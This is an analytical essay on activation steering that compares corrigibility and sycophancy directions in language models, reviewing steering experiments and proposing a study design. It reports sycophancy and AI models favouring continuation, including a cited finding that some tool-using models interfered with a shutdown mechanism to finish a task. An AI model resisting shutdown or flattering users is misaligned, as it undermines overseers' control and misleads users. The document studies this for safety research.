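The researchers' examples of relevant features are more useful for comparing corrigibility with sycophancy. They list five for each behaviour, and one of these, "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", is on both lists. The other corrigibility features concern things like self-reflection and accepting feedback, while the sycophancy features all concern agreement.

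If this feature was part of the original vectors, it was more active for the corrigible and sycophantic answers than for their opposites. But the researchers added some features based only on their descriptions, and the list doesn't show which ones. GPT-4o-mini's instructions also define corrigibility as "willingness or agreement to be corrected", so the model might have chosen a feature about agreement because the words match. The lists contain only five of the 20 relevant features for each behaviour, so the full overlap could be larger or smaller than one in five.

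### People-pleasing and positive emotion

A 2026 experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B compared sycophancy with a "compliance" direction, but "compliance" meant seeking approval, not following instructions. The researchers averaged the models' activations over 600 short stories for each of 21 emotions. They also removed the main directions along which neutral stories on the same topics varied, to reduce the influence of topic and style.

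The researchers averaged over approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing to get a compliance direction **k**, and over happy, loving and proud to get a positive-emotion direction **p**. The cosine similarity between **k** and **p** was a little over 0.7. To find out which of them drives sycophancy, the researchers removed the component of **k** along **p** and steered with the remainder, **r**. All three vectors have length 1.

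The test used 100 prompts in which users made delusional or pseudoscientific claims, proposed bad business ideas, or were wrong about code. Without steering, Qwen was sycophantic on about 20% of prompts and Gemma on about 17%. Adding the full compliance direction raised these rates to about 80% and 62%. Adding **r** lowered sycophancy in both models while the replies stayed warm. The researchers infer that approval-seeking does not drive sycophancy, and that the compliance direction increases it through what it shares with happiness, love and pride.

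In Qwen, however, adding **r** lowered sycophancy only to about 18%, a difference of roughly two prompts from the unsteered model. The safer conclusion is that removing positive emotion eliminated the increase rather than reversing it.

The researchers also ran the comparison the other way round. They removed compliance from the positive-emotion direction, and the remainder still raised sycophancy. This isn't independent support, because with a cosine of 0.74 the remainder is about

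0.67**p** − 0.74**r**.

Adding the remainder means adding **p** and subtracting a good deal of **r**. If **p** raises sycophancy, **r** lowers it, and their effects are roughly linear, then adding the remainder has to raise sycophancy.

These directions come from stories about characters with particular feelings, and a model may represent a character's people-pleasing differently from its own compliance. Every user in the test was also wrong or asking for unwarranted approval, so the experiment can't show how **r** would affect a model's response to a valid correction or to an operator's instruction. It does suggest checking a corrigibility vector for positive emotion. If models sound warmer when they consent than when they refuse, the vector will contain that emotion, and adding the vector could increase sycophancy through that emotion alone.

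### Responses to shutdown

In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) looked for a single direction underlying a very small model's choice between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP. The direction is the gradient of the model's preference for KEEP over STOP at layer 10, averaged over 24 scenarios. It is the change to the activation that increases this preference fastest on average. Half of the scenarios concerned shutdown of the model itself, and half concerned another process.

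Steering against this direction changed 4 of 53 eligible KEEP answers about the model's own shutdown and none of the 70 about another process. Davaripour suggests that a single direction may not capture all shutdown behaviour. If so, a vector that makes a model accept its own shutdown might not stop it from protecting another system.

Four changes are too few to show this, though. In each case, the model already chose STOP when the options came in the opposite order, so the steering may only have overcome a preference for one answer letter. The test also measured which letter the model preferred, without giving it an actual process to stop. It didn't include sycophancy.

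### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly compared corrigibility and sycophancy directions in the same model. Panickssery and colleagues had both vectors for the same two models, but they published cosines only between layers and between the base and chat versions of a model. Their code is public, so the basic comparison would take little work. But their vectors come from consent questions and opinion questions, so the result would be hard to interpret for the reasons above.

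A better experiment would vary the speaker's authority and the validity of the correction separately, for both facts and instructions. The table shows what an accurate and corrigible model should do while copying a database.

| Speaker | Correction | Claim, such as "The backup is in folder B" | Instruction, such as "Stop the copy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | Warranted | Accept it | Stop |
| In charge | Unwarranted | Reject it and explain why | Stop and state the disagreement |
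| Not in charge | Warranted | Accept it | Continue and tell the person in charge |
| Not in charge | Unwarranted | Reject it | Continue |

The right response to a claim depends only on the second column, and the right response to an instruction depends only on the first. A model with a single tendency to yield would treat both kinds of correction alike. The prompts would have to describe both speakers as equally accurate about facts. Otherwise the model could treat authority as a sign of reliability, since models give more weight to sources described as accurate.

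*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) lists sets of questions about whether the model would accept a goal that is more helpful and harmless, neutral, or more dangerous, so they already vary the validity of the change. The dangerous goals would test refusal of harmful requests as well as corrigibility, so harmless mistakes, such as stopping a copy too early, are a better place to start.

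The agent should have real tools in a sealed test environment, so that researchers can record whether the job stops. Schlatter and others, whom Davaripour cites, found that some tool-using frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. A study of internal representations would need a model with public weights that sometimes interferes, because a model that always stops gives researchers no variation in behavior to explain. Researchers should also let the agent comment before it acts, which would help fill all four cells of the earlier table. Compliance under stated disagreement is the most important case because **c** and **a** have opposite signs there.

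The researchers could then build one direction each for sycophantic agreement, acceptance of warranted factual corrections, and compliance with authorised instructions. They would steer along each direction and measure all three behaviours, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did for praise and the two kinds of agreement. They should also measure compliance with instructions from people who have no authority.

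Kelkar and colleagues' tests of role vectors showed that measuring angles alone would not be enough. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models along about 50 directions each and scored every reply for 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant, but the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how strongly steering one behaviour changed the other.

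One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So subtracting a sycophancy vector might make an agent less corrigible even if adding a corrigibility vector didn't make it more sycophantic. Researchers would need to test both.

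Ong and colleagues also found that about 64% of the variance in the effects followed a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies. An apparent link between sycophancy and corrigibility could therefore come from a change in how much the agent writes. Recording whether the job stops would help avoid this problem.

The most informative test would be to subtract the sycophancy vector when the engineer gives an unwarranted instruction. If the agent voiced more disagreement but still stopped, the vector would mainly affect agreement, and a developer could suppress sycophancy without losing control of the agent. If the agent stopped less often, agreeing and stopping would share something that affects what the agent does. If it obeyed strangers less but the engineer as often as before, the intervention would have improved its corrigibility. Testing one model would not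 be enough, because the result could differ between models, as it did when Baez and colleagues compared factual and opinion sycophancy in Gemma and Llama.
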